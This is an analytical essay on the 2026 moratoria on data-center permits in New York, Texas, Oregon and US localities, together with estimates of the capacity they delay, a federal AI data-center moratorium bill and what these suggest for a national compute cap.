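Hochul's order pauses the environmental permits that state officials have discretion to refuse. It covers new sites and expansions but does not affect local permits, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. Applications that the state had already accepted as complete can continue. Data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain kinds of research are exempt. The research exemption includes Empire AI, a consortium that runs AI computers for New York universities, which suggests that the order is not aimed at AI.

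The governor's office describes the pause as lasting up to a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that the order has no fixed end date. The pause runs until the state's Department of Public Service finishes studying how data centers affect the grid, water, air and nearby communities, so a late study would prolong it.

The reasons for the order are the same ones county boards give. Hochul cited utility bills, water and noise when she signed it (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). The order also cites nearly 12 GW of data-center requests for grid connections (isoclivecivic, 2026, *New York State E.O. 62*), which is more than a third of the state's peak demand.

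Far less than the 12 GW requested was close to construction. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) values the halted projects at $10 billion in its headline. At Epoch AI's cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, or about $12 billion without the computers, that would buy between 0.3 and 0.8 GW, or 2% to 7% of the requests. Most of the rest was presumably speculative or too early in development to halt.

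### Texas freezes permits, then resumes

Texas has much more at stake. In late 2025 its governor, Greg Abbott, said he wanted the state to be the "epicenter of AI development". By the following summer, data centers had become unpopular with voters of both parties, and he was running for reelection. On August 3 he stopped new data centers from connecting to the grid while ERCOT, the grid operator, audited every project in the queue. Developers had to report their expected power and water use, their owners and their tax breaks.

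That pause left out data centers that planned to generate their own power. Abbott closed most of that gap on September 21 by ordering the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to stop issuing permits for data-center projects until ERCOT and the state's water planners had finished their audits (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). TCEQ issues the air permits that gas plants and diesel generators need, and the stormwater permits that large sites need before they can clear land.

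Two advocacy groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the freeze order, including at least six new stormwater permits (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). The governor had told the agency to stop "all permits related to data center projects", but the agency described its pause as covering work "directly supporting data centers" (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*). After the groups published their list, the agency suspended the stormwater permits. It then shut down its whole automated filing system and made applicants submit paper forms for staff to read.

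The freeze on environmental permits lasted less than eight weeks. On November 13 Abbott's office told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information about effects on communities, and the agency resumed issuing permits, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). ERCOT had answers from 93% of 465 projects but had not yet reported its findings. It plans to report them on December 10, and the state's electricity regulators are due to discuss them a week later. The August pause on grid connections was also meant to last until the audit was complete.

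Texas may not keep issuing permits for long. Abbott lost the November 3 election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who takes office in January and has promised an "immediate moratorium" until the legislature passes new protections. *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk's plans* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that her proposals would make data-center companies hire union labor and give up non-disclosure agreements.

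Oregon was the third state with a moratorium. It had already frozen the use of state land for data centers, and in October it extended the freeze to air and water-discharge permits.

| Pause | What it stops | What it leaves alone | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local moratoria | zoning and local permits | approved projects, land outside the boundary | more than 300 by October |
| New York | state environmental permits, 50 MW and up | local permits, complete applications, exempt uses | in force, study due around July 2027 |
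| Texas, from August | grid connections | sites that run on their own power | audit report due December 10 |
| Texas, from September | state air and stormwater permits | permits already issued | ended in November |
| Oregon | use of state land, air and water-discharge permits | projects that need none of these | runs to July 1, 2027 |

Each of these moratoria pauses a type of approval, so a developer who already has that approval, or doesn't need it, can keep building. None of them caps how many megawatts data centers may use.

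### How much capacity the pauses delay

In October, SemiAnalysis reviewed the pauses project by project and found that about 21 GW of planned capacity lay in areas with moratoria, but that only three projects, totaling about 2.3 GW, were likely to be delayed. It expected 38 GW to open in the United States in 2027, a pace of about 2.3 GW every three weeks. The estimate leaves out the Texas permit freeze.

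Most moratoria missed because they applied to the wrong site, the wrong permit or the wrong time. For a single project, the effect is roughly

delay = end of the pause − date the developer would otherwise have had the approval

or zero if that is negative. Suppose a county stops approving data centers from June 2026 to June 2027. A project that got its zoning in April loses nothing, and neither does one just across the county line. A project whose vote was due in September 2027 also loses nothing, provided that county staff keep working on its application. Only a project with a vote due during the pause has to wait, for six months if the vote was due in December. Even that may not postpone the opening. If the grid connection takes three years and the building takes one, the developer can lose six months and still finish before the power arrives.

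Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted 45 projects worth $68 billion that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

The two counts differ partly because they cover different things. SemiAnalysis counts projects that it expects a moratorium to delay beyond the dates in its own forecast. Data Center Watch counts projects that met opposition of any kind, including lawsuits and refused rezonings as well as moratoria. It also adds up the full value of each project, so delaying a project briefly counts as much as canceling it. A project that SemiAnalysis never expected to open could appear only in Data Center Watch's count.

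The gap between Data Center Watch's three-month total and SemiAnalysis's estimate for all current moratoria is smaller in gigawatts than the headlines suggest. At Epoch AI's costs per gigawatt, Data Center Watch's $68 billion comes to 1.8 GW if the announced values include computers and 5.7 GW if they don't. The higher figure seems more likely because it makes the average project about 130 MW, a normal size for a new campus, while the lower one makes it 40 MW. Data Center Watch's total is therefore probably two or three times the SemiAnalysis estimate, a plausible difference given how much more Data Center Watch counts.

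Each organization also has a commercial interest. SemiAnalysis sells its data-center model, which covers more than 5,000 facilities, and offers other models to cloud companies and investors. Its customers need accurate forecasts, though many of them have a financial stake in the construction boom. Data Center Watch is a project of 10a Labs, an AI security company that probably gets more attention if opposition looks like a serious risk. I would still trust the SemiAnalysis figure more as an estimate of delayed megawatts, because SemiAnalysis starts from individual projects and checks which approval each one still needs.

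 Its weak point is that it can't show projects that developers never proposed because a county looked hostile.

A third figure, that half of the American capacity due in 2026 would be late or canceled, is unrelated to the moratoria. Knuhtsen and colleagues trace it to an April Bloomberg article about the industry's dependence on Chinese electrical parts, whose claim other outlets then restated more strongly.

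### The outlook for 2028

The moratoria came too late to affect 2027 much. About three-quarters of the 33.8 GW of data-center capacity due that year in the top 20 states was already under construction, according to *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), a SemiAnalysis review published just before the midterm elections.

Barkin and colleagues expect American developers to add another 62.2 GW in 2028, most of which has not been started. The unstarted projects still need many of their approvals, so a pause in the next few months could delay them. Texas accounts for close to 30% of the total, or about 18 GW, and they consider a long freeze there the biggest risk to their forecast.

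Of the 20 nominees for governor in ten of the states with the most capacity due in 2028, nine wanted a pause on new construction and 11 wanted conditions, with both parties split about evenly. If a supporter of a pause won wherever one was running, states with about 30 GW due in 2028 would have governors who favor a pause. If the less restrictive candidate won everywhere, that figure would fall to 5.7 GW. Texas accounts for around 60% of the 30 GW, and Hinojosa, who won there, favors a pause.

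Not all capacity in such a state would be delayed, and much depends on how long a new Texas pause lasts. The legislature meets from January 12 to May 31, 2027. If Hinojosa restored the freeze on taking office and lifted it at the end of the session, it would last about four months. If she kept it until new laws took effect in late summer, it would last about seven. Developers can reduce the effect of either version by collecting as many permits as possible in the weeks before she takes office. Barkin and colleagues estimated the total interruption at eight months to a year, but they wrote before the agency resumed issuing permits.

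### Stopping, supervising or paying

AI Now wants states and localities to stop the expansion of AI data centers. Some Texas campaigners take a similar view. A FracTracker researcher called the state's on-and-off freeze "political theatre" and asked for a true moratorium.

The Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, prefers oversight to pauses. One argument for that position is that a data center's effects depend on its location, power source and cooling, and Randolph quotes Eric Sjöstedt of Virginia Tech warning against a "blanket solution" for that reason. For example, a cooling system that saves water can use much more electricity, so a rule that helps a dry county could hurt one with a weak grid. Jonathan Koomey, an energy-efficiency researcher, told her that some data centers are necessary and that the question is where to put them.

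Those points count against a uniform ban if the aim is to limit local harm, but much less if the aim is to limit AI compute, since a chip does the same calculations wherever it is.

The industry has mostly tried to address the objections. Barkin and colleagues report that developers are offering credits toward household electricity bills, and that Amazon and Google have begun to give up non-disclosure agreements. They are not very worried about candidates who only want to impose conditions, because a developer can pay for a grid upgrade or redesign the cooling and then build. Under a pause, a developer has no such option until the state reopens approvals.

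### A moratorium based on AI risk

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill is a different kind of moratorium. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, presents it as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) opens with warnings from AI researchers and executives. They include computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity, and remarks by the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic that they would support slowing down if others did too. Several of the other warnings are about lost jobs.

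The halt would end only when Congress had passed laws that met three sets of conditions and expressly lifted it. The laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before their release, ensure that workers share in the gains from AI, and address the concerns of the local campaigns, including electricity bills, the environment, subsidies and a community's right to refuse a site. New York's pause, by contrast, ends when officials finish a study.

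The bill covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, whatever its size. It also covers sites above 20 MW that either use liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to one rack. The rack threshold is well chosen because ordinary racks commonly draw less than 20 kilowatts and standard AI racks draw far more. The bill counts connected sites under common control as one, which would stop a developer from avoiding the 20 MW threshold by splitting a campus among subsidiaries.

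The bill's main provision is that construction could not "commence or proceed", so it would stop work on the roughly 25 GW already under way for 2027, which none of the state or local pauses does. The bill would also forbid upgrades to existing AI data centers. Installing racks of newer chips would probably count as an upgrade, because the definition of a data center includes its server racks, although the bill doesn't define the word. On that reading, the bill would also prevent the growth in compute that better chips allow under a fixed power cap.

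The bill also partly addresses spillover by banning exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws, so a company couldn't simply ship its chips to a neighboring country. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas and conduct inspections to enforce the bill, and would publish a quarterly report that included each site's energy use.

The bill would not limit existing data centers. Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about ten days at 40% of its peak 8-bit speed. Two of the treaty proposals would ban training runs of that size. Federal approval of new AI products might stop a company from releasing the resulting model, but Congress would first have to pass a separate law requiring that approval.

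*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), an Associated Press report published by PBS, described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber. The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee in March and will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

### Lessons for a national cap

The local pauses had little effect, but this is weak evidence that a national cap would fail too. Many of the pauses did not apply to developers' projects because the sites were outside the area covered or the projects needed a different permit. A national limit would apply to every site in the country, and a limit on power would cover most projects whatever permits they needed.

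Timing would be harder to fix. If Congress had frozen new construction starts in November 2026, the 25 GW already under construction would still have opened in 2027. For comparison, AI used about 30 GW worldwide at the end of 2025, though not all of the new capacity is for AI. A cap that spared projects under way, as New York's order spares complete applications, would have done little before 2028. A cap that stopped them would probably have led to years of lawsuits from owners with billions of dollars in half-finished buildings.

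Public support for the pauses also might not carry over to a cap on AI. Voters in both parties dislike data centers, which makes limits on them politically possible in a way they weren't a year earlier. But a developer that pays for the grid upgrade, cuts its water use and lowers its neighbors' bills has addressed most of the complaints behind the moratoria, and it can still fill the building with AI chips. A cap meant to reduce the dangers of AI would need to keep its support after the industry had met those demands.

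Texas shows how much administrative work a cap would take. Despite a direct order from the governor, a state agency kept clearing permits for weeks because its filing system ran automatically, and outside groups were the ones who noticed. Until the August audit, the state had no full account of who owned the projects in its queue or how much power they would use. The answers from the 465 projects may prove more useful for a future cap than the freeze itself, since any government that wanted to ration megawatts would first need the same information for the whole country.
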